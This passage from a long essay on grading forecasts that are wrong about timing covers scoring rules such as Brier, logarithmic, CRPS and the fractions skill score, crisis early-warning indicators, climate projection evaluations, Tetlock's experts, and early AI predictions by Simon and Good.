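But the answer depends heavily on the plausible range. If the range had been 20 years, the engineer's credit would have been 0.49. The index also doesn't account for what caused the break, so the engineer would earn the same 0.77 if a ship had caused it. Meehl admitted that the index was tentative. It is most useful as a reminder that whether a seven-year error is large depends on what people could have guessed without the theory.

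### What makes a repair acceptable

A good record justifies repairing a theory after a failure, but not every repair is acceptable. Meehl took three tests from Lakatos: the changed assumption should lead to new predictions, those predictions should be confirmed, and the change should come from the theory's own ideas. He also warned against gerrymandering. If supporters use a new assumption to explain why the theory failed in one case, they must also accept what it implies for the cases where the theory succeeded.

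The discovery of Neptune passes all three. As Worrall describes, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and assumed that there was an eighth planet. That assumption alone would have been an easy way to save the theory, but they also used Newton's laws to calculate the planet's position and mass from the errors in Uranus's orbit. If astronomers had looked there and found nothing, the repair would have failed. Astronomers later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. That proposal was just as respectable at the time, and it did fail, so we can't always tell a good repair from a bad one when it is first proposed.

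Chemists explained the ozone hole by adding reactions on polar clouds. This was a good change because it implied high levels of chlorine monoxide over Antarctica, and an aircraft then found them. ECRI made a bad change when it moved the recession it had forecast from 2011 to 2012, because the revised data that were supposed to reveal the recession showed continued growth.

A forecaster who misses a date should at least give a new one, but a new date alone can't be tested until it arrives. A good revision usually gives people something to check sooner. Suppose the cable is still whole after five years, and the engineer says it has been losing 2% of its steel a year instead of 4%, so it will reach the 30% threshold in year ten. If the cable had lost 10% at the first inspection, it should have lost 20% by now, and an inspector can open it to check.

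If the inspector finds a loss of about 20%, the engineer was right about the rust but wrong about its speed, and the owner should plan for year ten. A loss of 30% would mean the original rate was correct and the cable is stronger than the engineer thought, so there is no particular reason to pick year ten as the date. If the loss is still 10%, the rust has stopped, and the engineer has no grounds for naming any date.

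## Scoring forecasts of when

Opening the cable would show whether the engineer was right about the rust, but the owner may also want to know how good the original forecast was compared with other people's. That requires a scoring rule, a formula for grading a probability forecast against what happened. The best-known rules are for yes-or-no questions. To apply them to dates, a grader must first choose a period and ask whether the event happened within it, and the choice of period can determine which forecaster scores best.

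### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% always gets 0.25.

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. The 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score most in how it treats confident errors, because the Brier score cannot exceed 1 and the logarithmic score has no upper limit. Taken literally, Bloomberg's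 100% forecast of a recession that never came gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

Both rules are strictly proper. By the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, this means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe, and only by doing so. For the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes *q* and reports *x*. The expected penalty is:

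q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = q(1 − q) + (x − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (x − q)² is zero only if x = q, so the expected penalty is lowest when forecasters report the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the gap weren't squared, those expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, and the forecaster could do better by exaggerating.

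### A warner against the base rate

Suppose that an event comes in year five. At the start of each year, forecaster A gives it a 60% chance of coming that year, while forecaster B looks up the base rate and says 10%. Their average Brier scores are:

A: (4 × 0.6² + 0.4²) / 5 = 0.32

B: (4 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 5 = 0.17

B wins easily, despite giving no hint that year five would be different from any other year. B also wins on the logarithmic score, by 0.54 to 0.84. A's 60% chance every year implies only a 0.4⁴ = 2.6% chance of four years without the event. A deserves the worse score because it was badly wrong about how soon the event would come.

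But many people who use forecasts don't need the exact year. Suppose we ask both forecasters, at the start of each year, whether the event will come within three years. Their beliefs now imply 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% for A and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% for B. The right answer is no in years one and two and yes in years three, four and five:

A: (2 × 0.936² + 3 × 0.064²) / 5 = 0.353

B: (2 × 0.271² + 3 × 0.729²) / 5 = 0.348

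That is nearly a tie. The table repeats the calculation for other windows.

| Will it come within... | A (60% a year) | B (10% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.320 | 0.170 |
| 2 years | 0.434 | 0.284 |
| 3 years | 0.353 | 0.348 |
| 4 years | 0.190 | 0.368 |
| 5 years | 0.000 | 0.349 |

In every row, the forecasters hold the same beliefs and the scoring rule is proper. Yet A's first four warnings are all false alarms with a one-year window and all correct with a five-year window. A proper rule stops forecasters from gaining by misreporting their beliefs, but it doesn't stop their supporters from choosing a favourable window afterwards.

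The table is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the five answers averaged in each score all depend on the date of a single event.

### The double penalty

Meteorologists have a similar problem when they score rain forecasts. Suppose a model predicts a storm of the right size and shape but puts it 10 km too far east. A grader who checks each place separately records a false alarm where the model put the storm and a miss where the rain fell. A model that predicted no storm gets only the miss. Zhao and Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Hourly Precipitation Forecast Skill with the Fractions Skill Score*, attribute this "double penalty" to slight displacements in space or time.

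The same thing happens with dates. A forecaster who was certain that our event would come in year four, when it came in year five, is wrong about both years and gets an average Brier score of 2/5 = 0.40. Someone who said 0% every year is wrong only about year five and gets a better score of 0.20. Certainty about year one would also have scored 0.40, even though that date was further off.

Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean of the UK Met Office offered a remedy, the fractions skill score. Roberts and Lean (2008), in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, divide the map into small squares and mark the ones where rainfall passes a threshold. Around each square they draw a larger window and work out what fraction of it is wet, once for the forecast and once for the radar image. If both windows contain 6 wet squares out of 25,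 the forecast counts as correct there, even if it was wrong about the square in the middle. With *O* for the observed fraction and *M* for the model's, the score is:

FSS = 1 − [mean of (O − M)²] / [mean of O² + mean of M²]

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The grader calculates the score over larger and larger windows. If the forecast puts a narrow band of rain in the wrong place, the score stays at zero until the window is wider than the error, and it reaches about a half when the window is twice as wide as the error. Users can then see at what scale they can trust the map. On ten days of summer storms, the Met Office's 1 km model became acceptably accurate at scales of about 40 to 70 km, which were 10 to 20 km smaller than those for its 12 km model.

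We can do the same with time by replacing the squares with years. For a single event that comes *D* years away from its forecast date, with a window of *n* years, the formula reduces to:

FSS = 1 − D / n (or zero if *n* is less than *D*)

If the engineer had named year five and the cable snapped in year twelve, the forecast would score zero with a window of seven years or less, 0.50 with a window of 14 years and 0.67 with a window of 21 years. The forecaster who was one year out scores 0.67 with a window of three years.

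This is fairer to near misses, but a wide enough window brings any single date close to full marks, so forecasters with bad dates have an incentive to ask for a wide one. The usual pass mark of about a half is also better understood as a convention. Roberts and Lean describe it as the score of a forecast that gives every square the same small probability of rain, but if rain covers 1% of the map, that forecast scores only 0.02 under their formula.

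### Warning systems for financial crises

Economists who try to predict financial crises usually fix the time window in advance. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) counts a warning as correct if a currency crisis follows within 24 months and as a false alarm otherwise. It defines a crisis as a month in which a combined index of falls in a country's currency and foreign reserves is more than three standard deviations above its average. It tracks 15 indicators, such as exports and the real exchange rate, each with a threshold for issuing a warning.

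To choose the threshold, they used the noise-to-signal ratio:

(share of quiet months with a warning) / (share of pre-crisis months with a warning)

An indicator that gives warnings at random has a ratio of about 1. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) repeated the exercise on 23 countries and found that the real exchange rate had the best ratio, 0.25. Share prices had a ratio of 1.59, so they gave warnings more often in quiet times than before crises.

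Those figures come from the same data used to set the thresholds. To test how the system would have performed just before the Asian crisis of 1997, Berg and Pattillo set the thresholds using data only up to April 1995, because in April 1997 nobody could yet know whether a more recent warning was correct. They then tested a version that combines the indicators into one probability of a crisis. The table shows the results from May 1995 to December 1997, counting each month in each country separately.

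| When to give a warning | Pre-crisis months with a warning | False warnings | Months classified correctly | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 25% | 31 of 122 | 52 of 83 | 69% | 0.61 |
| Probability above 50% | 5 of 122 | 1 of 6 | 74% | 0.07 |
| Never | 0 of 122 | None | 73% | Undefined |

With the 25% cutoff, the system missed most pre-crisis months and most of its warnings were false. It was still better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of the months with a warning and 24% of the months without one.

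A system can score well on two of the columns, the share of months classified correctly and the noise-to-signal ratio, by rarely warning. Never warning classifies 73% of months correctly, more than the 25% cutoff does, because most months don't come before a crisis. The 50% cutoff has a very good noise-to-signal ratio even though it missed 96% of the pre-crisis months.

Graciela Kaminsky (2000) defended the approach after examining 102 financial crises in 20 countries. She argued that the Asian crises were not a new kind and that, like earlier ones, they struck economies already in distress. Berg and Pattillo's results partly support her. The system's average probabilities for 1996 explained 28% of the variation in countries' rankings by crisis severity in 1997. It had some ability to identify vulnerable countries, but it was poor at predicting when crises would occur.

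The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, uses a three-year window for banking crises. To rule out indicators that rarely give a warning, it requires a threshold to catch at least two-thirds of crises for a red warning and 90% for an amber one. According to BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018), once an indicator passes its threshold, a crisis follows within that window about half the time. Some of the other warnings came five or six years before a crisis, and these count as false alarms even if the indicator stayed above its threshold until the crisis began. BIS considers it unrealistic to expect precise timing from these indicators.

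Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius, economists at the BIS, argued in *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (2012) that a warning can be too early as well as too late. They wanted at least one year's notice because banks get a year to comply with a demand for extra capital, and officials usually watch a trend for a while before they act. They also set a limit of five years because booms are popular and restrictions that arrive too early lose political support. A warning six years ahead would therefore fail their test even if it were correct.

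*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) graded each indicator separately at different distances from a crisis. It measured the chance that an indicator is higher at a random time before a crisis than at a random quiet time, which is 50% for a useless indicator and 100% for a perfect one. Two indicators consistently beat the rest. The credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending has risen above its long-term trend, worked best at longer horizons, while the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments worked best when a crisis was close. An average over the whole window would have hidden this difference, which matters to a regulator who needs time to act.

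### Scoring a whole range of dates

Instead of answering separate questions about each window, a forecaster can spread 100% of probability across all the possible dates. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades all of it at once. Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the event has happened by time *s*. At each moment we take the Brier score for the question "Has it happened yet?" and add the results up over time. If the event comes at time *t*:

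CRPS = ∫ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

The term 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The score is in years because the integral is over time. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the score is the size of the error. With yearly forecasts, the integral becomes a sum.

The table shows scores for four forecasts, made at the start of year one, of the event, which happened in year five. The third forecaster gave a 40% probability to year four, 20% each to years three and five, and 10% each to years two and six.

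| Forecast | Probability given to year five | Logarithmic score | CRPS in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60% every year | 1.5% | 4.18 | 2.89 |
| B: 10% every year | 6.6% | 2.72 | 2.07 |
| Spread around year four | 20% | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Certain of year four | 0% | Infinite | 1.00 |

The scores in the last column no longer include the double penalty. The forecaster who was certain of year four did worst of these when we scored each year separately, but now beats both A and B. The logarithmic score gives no credit for being close. As *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) explains, it ignores the probabilities given to outcomes that did not occur, so putting probability on year four scores no better than putting it on year forty.

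The CRPS is usually the better choice for comparing mechanisms, because being a year out suggests more understanding than being 35 years out. But it penalizes a forecast equally for being a year early or a year late. An owner who plans to close the bridge just before the forecast date would much rather have the cable fail a year after that date than a year before it.

The result also depends on which forecasts the grader includes. B beats A on the forecasts they made in year one. But if both repeat the same yearly probabilities until the event comes, and we average the CRPS of all five forecasts, A wins with 1.30 to B's 3.01. By year five, A expects the event almost at once, while B still expects to wait about ten years. A could fairly ask for credit for all five forecasts, and B could fairly reply that A's first was the worst, so they should agree on which forecasts count before they start.

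### Events that have not happened yet

It is a mistake to score only the forecasts that have come due and leave the others for later. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows why, using a simulation of five forecasters and 10,000 products that fail after varying numbers of months. One forecaster had the best information and used it correctly. Another had the same information but always predicted failure too soon.

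Over all the products, the accurate forecaster had a better CRPS than the forecaster who always expected failure too soon, 0.50 months against 0.58. But after four months only about 21% of the products had failed, and on those alone the second forecaster scored better, 0.24 months against 0.32. These were all early failures, so a habit of predicting early failure looked like skill. Judging predictors of market crashes only by the crashes that have already happened would likewise favor those who expect crashes too soon.

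Some attempts to include the unresolved cases have the same fault. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a version of the CRPS that uses the full formula if the event has happened, and otherwise penalises only the probability given to dates that have already passed. It presented this rule as proper, but in Taggart and colleagues' simulation the forecaster who predicted failure too soon again scored best. Putting probability on dates after the cut-off worsens the score when the event comes early, but doesn't improve it when the event comes late. The best strategy is therefore to claim that the event will almost certainly have happened by just after the cut-off, whatever one really thinks.

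The solution is to cut off the forecast and the outcome at the same date. If grading stops after *T* years, we integrate the CRPS only up to *T*, whether or not the event has happened. For the logarithmic score, an event that hasn't happened by then gets −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to it happening after *T*. Both scores are proper for what the forecaster said about the period before *T*, but they don't measure who is right about later dates.

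At the end of year four in our example, before the event, B leads with 0.24 to 0.59 for the forecaster who spread probability around year four. If grading runs for ten years, B trails with 1.55 to the other forecaster's 0.60. Low probabilities nearly always score well until the event happens. Taggart and colleagues found a similar reversal between two of their forecasters, one of whom was ahead after six months and behind after twelve. If either side can stop the grading when it is ahead, the score means little.

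Often there is no single cut-off, because some cases drop out early. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, a 2026 paper, extends the method to these cases by passing the forecast through the same process that cut off the data. It assumes that, given what is known about each case, the reason for dropping out is unrelated to when the event would have happened. That assumption fails if owners replace the cables that look worst. The cables most likely to snap would then drop out before snapping, and a forecaster who had correctly expected them to snap would seem too pessimistic.

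The cut-off also affects which kind of date we should ask forecasters for. Taggart and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can fairly grade an average date when the outcomes stop at a fixed horizon, because the average depends on how late the latest dates are. A rule can fairly grade a median, or a date by which the forecaster is 90% sure the event will have happened. For the 90% date, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the event comes after it and 0.1 for each year the event comes before it. If the event hasn't happened by the end of the grading period, we count the years only up to then.

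### Choosing the window in advance

A grader who already knows the dates can make Baker's August 2002 warning right or wrong by choosing among reasonable rules. House prices peaked three years and eleven months later, so he was right by one month if we allow four years and wrong if we allow the three that BIS does. If the predicted event was the recession, which began five years and four months after his paper, he was wrong even with the five years that Drehmann and Juselius allow.

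A wide window also makes a forecast easier to get right by chance. In the US record, a year picked at random has a recession within four years either side about 74% of the time. A forecast that needs such a window should get very little credit for being right, and the fairest way to judge it is to compare it with a base-rate forecast scored with the same window.

The window should fit the decision that the forecast is for. A warning a month before a crisis comes too late for a bank that needs a year to raise capital, while an investor paying for put options may not be able to wait more than a year or two. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster and the grader should write down when the window opens and closes, what counts as the event, which forecasts they will score, and when they will stop. If the forecast has many users with different needs, they can agree to publish the score for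 every window, as in the table for A and B, so that each user can look at the row that matters to them.

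## Scoring the mechanism apart from the date

Even with the window fixed in advance, a measure such as the Brier score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who misunderstood the cause can get the same score as one who understood it but guessed an input badly. Climate scientists have found a way to tell the two apart without excusing every failed forecast.

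### Two tests for past climate projections

A projection of global warming combines a claim about physics with a guess about the future. The physics determines how much the planet warms when something upsets the balance between the energy it receives and the energy it loses. Scientists call that disturbance "forcing" and express it in watts per square metre. Future forcing depends largely on how much carbon dioxide and other gases people emit. A modeller can understand the physics well and still get the temperature wrong if, say, industry grows more slowly than expected.

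In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues graded the two parts separately. They searched for papers that projected global temperature and gave the carbon dioxide levels behind the projection, and found 11 papers with 14 projections, the earliest from 1970. They added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They compared each projection with what happened from its publication to 2017, or to the last year it covered if that came sooner.

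The first test compared projected and observed warming over time. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 passed, four showed too much warming, and three showed too little.

The second test compared warming per unit of forcing. To put the answer in degrees, the researchers multiplied it by 3.7, the forcing in watts per square metre from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

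warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling CO2 adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing. If temperature rises by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming from a doubling is 1.85°C. A modeller who expected twice the forcing, and therefore twice the warming, would get the same figure and pass this test of the mechanism.

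Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this second test. Five of them had failed the first, while J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection had passed the first and failed the second. Mitchell and several others at the time assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, ignoring the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, so their models warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two mistakes roughly cancelled out, so the projected temperatures came out about right.

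The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and below 0 for a projection worse than assuming no change. Mitchell's score fell from 0.91 on the first test to 0.41 on the second. Of the 17 projections, eight scored higher on the second test, eight lower and one the same. The average was 0.69 on both tests, so allowing for wrong forcings did not raise scores overall.

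These scores are more informative than the number of passes, because a projection passes whenever the records are too uncertain to rule it out. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection passed the second test with a score of 0.51, but the plausible range for that score was −0.11 to 0.94.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate about a projection his team was about to publish. They had run one climate model with three sets of assumptions about future emissions.

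| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | High extreme | Middle, "perhaps the most plausible" | Drastic cuts |
| Forcing | Rose 97% faster than it really did | Rose 27% faster than it really did | Roughly constant after 2000 |
| Warming over time | Too much (score 0.38) | Too much (score 0.48) | Too little (score 0.66) |
| Warming per unit of forcing | Passes (score 0.81) | Passes (score 0.79) | Too much (score 0.28) |

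Scenario B had 54% more warming than the world experienced. Dividing by its excess forcing gives the error in the model's response:

1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21

The model therefore warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing, and roughly half of the original error came from the forcing. Some of the remaining 21% arises because model trends use air temperature everywhere, while the observed records use water temperature at sea. This mismatch makes model trends look about 7% too high, and correcting for it leaves an error of about 13%.

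Much of the excess forcing came from methane and from halocarbons, the group of gases that includes CFCs. Hansen's forecast was too high partly because governments limited CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, acting on another forecast based on a mechanism.

All three scenarios used the same model, so a perfect test of the physics would give them the same score. Scenario C scores so badly because oceans take time to warm. The temperature keeps rising for a while after forcing levels off, so the model seems to warm too much for the forcing it receives. In Scenario A, the model seems to warm too little for its forcing. Judging by its first score, it overshot the real warming by about 62%, but its forcing grew 1.97 times as fast as the real forcing, so its warming per unit of forcing was 1.62 / 1.97, or 0.82, of the observed value. The same physics looks 21% too sensitive in Scenario B and 18%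 not sensitive enough in Scenario A. The second test is reliable only when the assumed inputs are reasonably close to what happened.

### What makes the second test fair

ECRI also blamed a wrong input when it said that its recession had not arrived because there had been no shock. But the climate modellers had written down their inputs before anyone knew the outcome. Hansen's team published the forcing for each scenario in advance, so anyone could check in 2020 what the team had assumed.

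Other scientists then estimated the actual forcing. Hausfather and colleagues used a set of 1,000 estimates and five separate records of global temperature. The estimates disagree somewhat, but nobody can adjust them to make a particular projection look accurate.

The researchers also applied the second test to every projection, including those it would make look worse. Otherwise, they could have used it to excuse Hansen while leaving Mitchell's 0.91 unchanged. A 1971 projection by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, whose model responded unusually weakly to carbon dioxide, failed both tests by showing too little warming.

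Caution is still warranted because the researchers chose their second test after the outcomes were known, and one of them, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute where Hansen's team built its model. But they published their data and code, so a sceptic can redo the calculation. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, links to both. The IPCC's later *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* plots a selection of the projections both ways.

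The second test excludes some scientific errors as well as bad guesses about the economy. As the economist Ross McKitrick (2020) explained, a modeller starts from emissions, works out how much of each gas will build up in the air, and then converts that into forcing. Only the emissions are a guess about human behaviour. If a modeller misjudged how much carbon dioxide the oceans and forests would absorb, the second test would not detect that scientific error. Most of the early projections overestimated future carbon dioxide levels, some by as much as 40 parts per million. A good score on the second test therefore confirms the model's response to forcing, but not the calculation of forcing from emissions.

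### Grading the housing, recession and ozone forecasts

The table grades the three historical cases, with size separated from the rest of form.

| | Housing (Baker, 2002) | Recession (ECRI, 2011) | Ozone (official estimates up to 1984) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right | Right that growth would slow, wrong that the economy would shrink | Right |
| Timing | About four years too early | No recession to date | At least fifteen years too late |
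| Form | Mostly right | Wrong | Right near 40 km, wrong over Antarctica |
| Size | Right, after inflation | Wrong | Far too small over Antarctica |

Baker has the best grades, but the chemists have much better evidence for their mechanism. So adding up the grades would be a poor way to judge who understood the cause. A fairer comparison would rescore each forecast as Hausfather's team did, if the forecasters left enough information.

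Baker wrote down the rents, vacancy rates and interest rates behind his argument, and anyone can check them against official statistics. But the date depended on how long buyers would stay optimistic, and he gave no figure for that. A grader therefore has no number to correct and must still mark his timing wrong. Anyone who rescored the rest of his forecast would also have to rescore the optimists, some of whom stated their inputs just as clearly.

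ECRI meets none of the conditions, because it added its missing shock only after the forecast had failed and had no independent way to identify one.

The yield curve is a better candidate for rescoring because its input is public and a grader can count every inversion. But rescoring can't help the recession forecasts of 2022, because their input wasn't wrong. The curve inverted, as the forecasts required, and no recession followed within the usual delay.

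The ozone estimates are most similar to the climate projections. The 1982 report stated its assumption about the growth of CFC use, and other scientists measured how much chlorine reached the stratosphere. A grader could therefore adjust for the later limits on CFCs, but that would not correct the error over Antarctica, which came from omitting the cloud reactions. Rescoring would rightly credit the chemists for the loss near 40 km and still count the Antarctic forecast as wrong.

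### The adjustments Tetlock tried

When Philip Tetlock graded political experts, he received many complaints that his scoring was unfair. In response, he changed the scoring in several ways to see whether the ranking changed. The hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, had the most to gain because they had done worse than the foxes.

Tetlock adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, which raised both groups' scores but still left hedgehogs behind. He also adjusted for cases where experts disputed what had happened, but foxes raised such disputes about as often as hedgehogs. Because hedgehogs gave more forecasts of 0% or 100%, he tried giving extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true. According to LeCompte, no reasonable bonus made up for the number that failed. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that some hedgehogs said they had made "the right mistake" by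 erring on the side of safety, but allowing for that did not close the gap either.

Partial credit for near misses could not easily close the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. In an invented example, a hedgehog gets 60 of 100 forecasts wrong and a fox gets 45 wrong, and each calls a third of those errors near misses. Even if all the near misses counted as correct, the hedgehog would still have 40 errors and the fox 30.

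| Credit for each near miss | Hedgehog's errors | Fox's errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Half | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Full | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Even if every near miss counts as a success, the hedgehog is still ten errors behind. Partial credit can change a ranking dramatically only if it is given to one side alone, which is how the experts wanted to use it.

Some hedgehogs also objected that Tetlock had not waited long enough. They believed the long-term trend was clear even if particular events were hard to predict. This is a broader version of the off-on-timing defence, and it might be true for any one expert. But the hedgehogs had very different ideologies and expected incompatible futures, so only a few of them could be right, however long Tetlock waited.

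When Tetlock averaged the hedgehogs' forecasts, the result was about as accurate as the foxes' average. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs evidently knew something useful, but each one took it too far, and their extreme errors cancelled out when combined. This supports consulting many people who rely on different mechanisms rather than trusting the one whose prediction most recently came true.

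### Why a famous hit can be a bad sign

The public tends to remember and trust someone who correctly forecast an extreme event. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that such a forecast can be evidence of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model and found results consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts published by The Wall Street Journal.

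Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who considers all the available information will seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to a single alarming signal predict them more often. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Christina Fang warned that we may end up giving forecaster-of-the-year awards to "a procession of cranks".

Suppose that the yearly change in house prices has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two forecasters see the same evidence, which points to the true change plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 10 points. Since half the variation in the evidence is noise, the best forecast is half of what the evidence suggests. If it points to a 20% fall, the careful forecaster predicts 10% and the rash one predicts 20%. Their average squared errors are:

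| | All years | Years when prices fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 50 | 250 |
| Rash forecaster | 100 | 100 |

The rash forecaster has twice the squared error over all years but looks far better in the year of the crash, which is the year people remember.

Success can also make later success more likely without any skill. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) pointed out that a firm with one lucky year starts the next with an advantage. An entrepreneur's big hit may be the only success among many failures.

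A critic on the blog Daily Speculations objected that the newspaper forecasts covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the study's measure of accuracy was unusual. The first objection matters because no US recession began in those three years, so we can't learn much from the newspaper data about people who predict recessions. But the argument about overreaction doesn't depend on those data, and the example above assumes only that evidence is noisy and extremes are rare.

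People who correctly predict a crash aren't necessarily rash, and a few may have had better evidence. To find out, we need their other forecasts, including the forgotten ones. Baker's 2002 warning is famous because prices eventually collapsed, so a fair judgement of his skill would also count the warnings that came to nothing. Hausfather's team avoided most of this problem by setting rules for which papers to include, instead of starting with famous projections.

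### Should only the stated forecast count?

The economist John Cochrane argued in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that grading forecasters on the dates they gave, whatever went wrong with the inputs, misses what economists are good at. They mostly study conditional questions, such as how much less people will work if a government raises taxes. He thought asking the average economist about next quarter's unemployment was like asking a scientist who studies tornadoes whether it will rain at the weekend. His example of success was Milton Friedman, who correctly predicted in 1968 that continued inflation would not reduce unemployment and would lead to stagflation, in which both are high. Friedman did this without publishing a quarterly inflation forecast.

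Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that conditional forecasts are very hard to grade. A government rarely adopts exactly the policy the forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster has plenty of "wiggle room" to say the condition was never met. They also saw no evidence that experts were better at conditional forecasts. They noted that people often judge a detailed story more likely than the bare event it contains. For example, people may rate a dam collapse that drowns many people as more likely than a mass drowning from any cause.

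Robin Hanson, another economist in the exchange, suggested grading only the forecasts whose conditions came true. This is fair, but if one condition in five is met, a researcher needs 500 forecasts to have 100 to grade. His suggestion also leaves open who decides whether a condition was met. Climate scientists can partly avoid that problem because forcing is a quantity. Emissions never followed Scenario B exactly, but a grader can measure how far they departed from it and adjust the result. Economists have no comparable measure of how closely a real tax reform matches the one in a forecast, so Gardner and Tetlock's objection is much stronger against Cochrane than it would be against Hansen.

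The strict view is right whenever forecasters choose their own excuses after the event, and whenever the purpose is to decide whose dates to rely on. Someone who has repeatedly been four years early may understand the cause perfectly, but a client who needs a date should use another forecaster. The strict view is also right about Friedman's admirers, since one conditional forecast picked from a long career because it was correct is no better as evidence than one correct crash call.

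Partial credit is justified when we want to know which premise was wrong and the forecaster stated the premises clearly enough for someone else to check. Without it, we would have wrongly rejected Hansen's physics because his methane and halocarbon projections were off, and wrongly kept Mitchell's because two errors happened to cancel.

Different people need the two scores, so a grader should publish both, as Hausfather's team did. A city that prepared for the temperatures in Scenario B would have planned for 54% too much warming, and knowing that half the error came from emissions would not have helped it. A government deciding how far to cut emissions controls part of the forcing itself, so it needs to know how the temperature will respond. The model's error in that response was about 21% at most.

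## AI forecasts in which direction, date and form came apart

AI forecasts are harder to grade than old climate projections, which scientists could check against temperature records. People disagree about what would count as the predicted event, and some of the best-known forecasts haven't reached their dates. The dates have passed for Herbert Simon's forecast about chess and Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* and the scenario *AI 2027* are still pending, so a grader can check only their premises and early milestones.

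### Simon and the chess champion

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics valued (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Simon was right about the direction and thirty years out on the date. He was also nearly right about the result, although Deep Blue won a match and not the title. But it won in a way that early researchers had not expected. In the 1950s Simon and his colleagues wrote a chess program that considered only a few moves, which it chose by rules of thumb, much as a person does. Deep Blue relied far more on speed. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and players had about three minutes per move on average:

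200 million × 180 = 36 billion positions

IBM's team also gave Deep Blue a good deal of chess knowledge, with help from grandmasters, so it didn't rely on speed alone. Still, no human plays by examining billions of positions.

According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI researchers believed that finding the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellectual behaviour. If they were right, other kinds of intelligent machine should have followed the chess champion fairly soon. But Deep Blue could only play chess. Its success supported the loose claim that faster machines and better programs would eventually beat the best players, but not the claim that chess would explain thought.

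People often quote a second forecast of Simon's, from 1960, that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser found from the context that Simon was forecasting only what machines would be capable of. Simon still expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

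In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain, able to help design better ones, would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. In those eleven years, his estimate of the remaining wait had grown from 20 years to 24. He gave ranges rather than single dates, but they were too narrow.

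The famous optimists were not typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% after more than 50 years. Few people would say that such a machine existed by 2022, 50 years after the survey, so the largest group was right.

### Hinton and the radiologists

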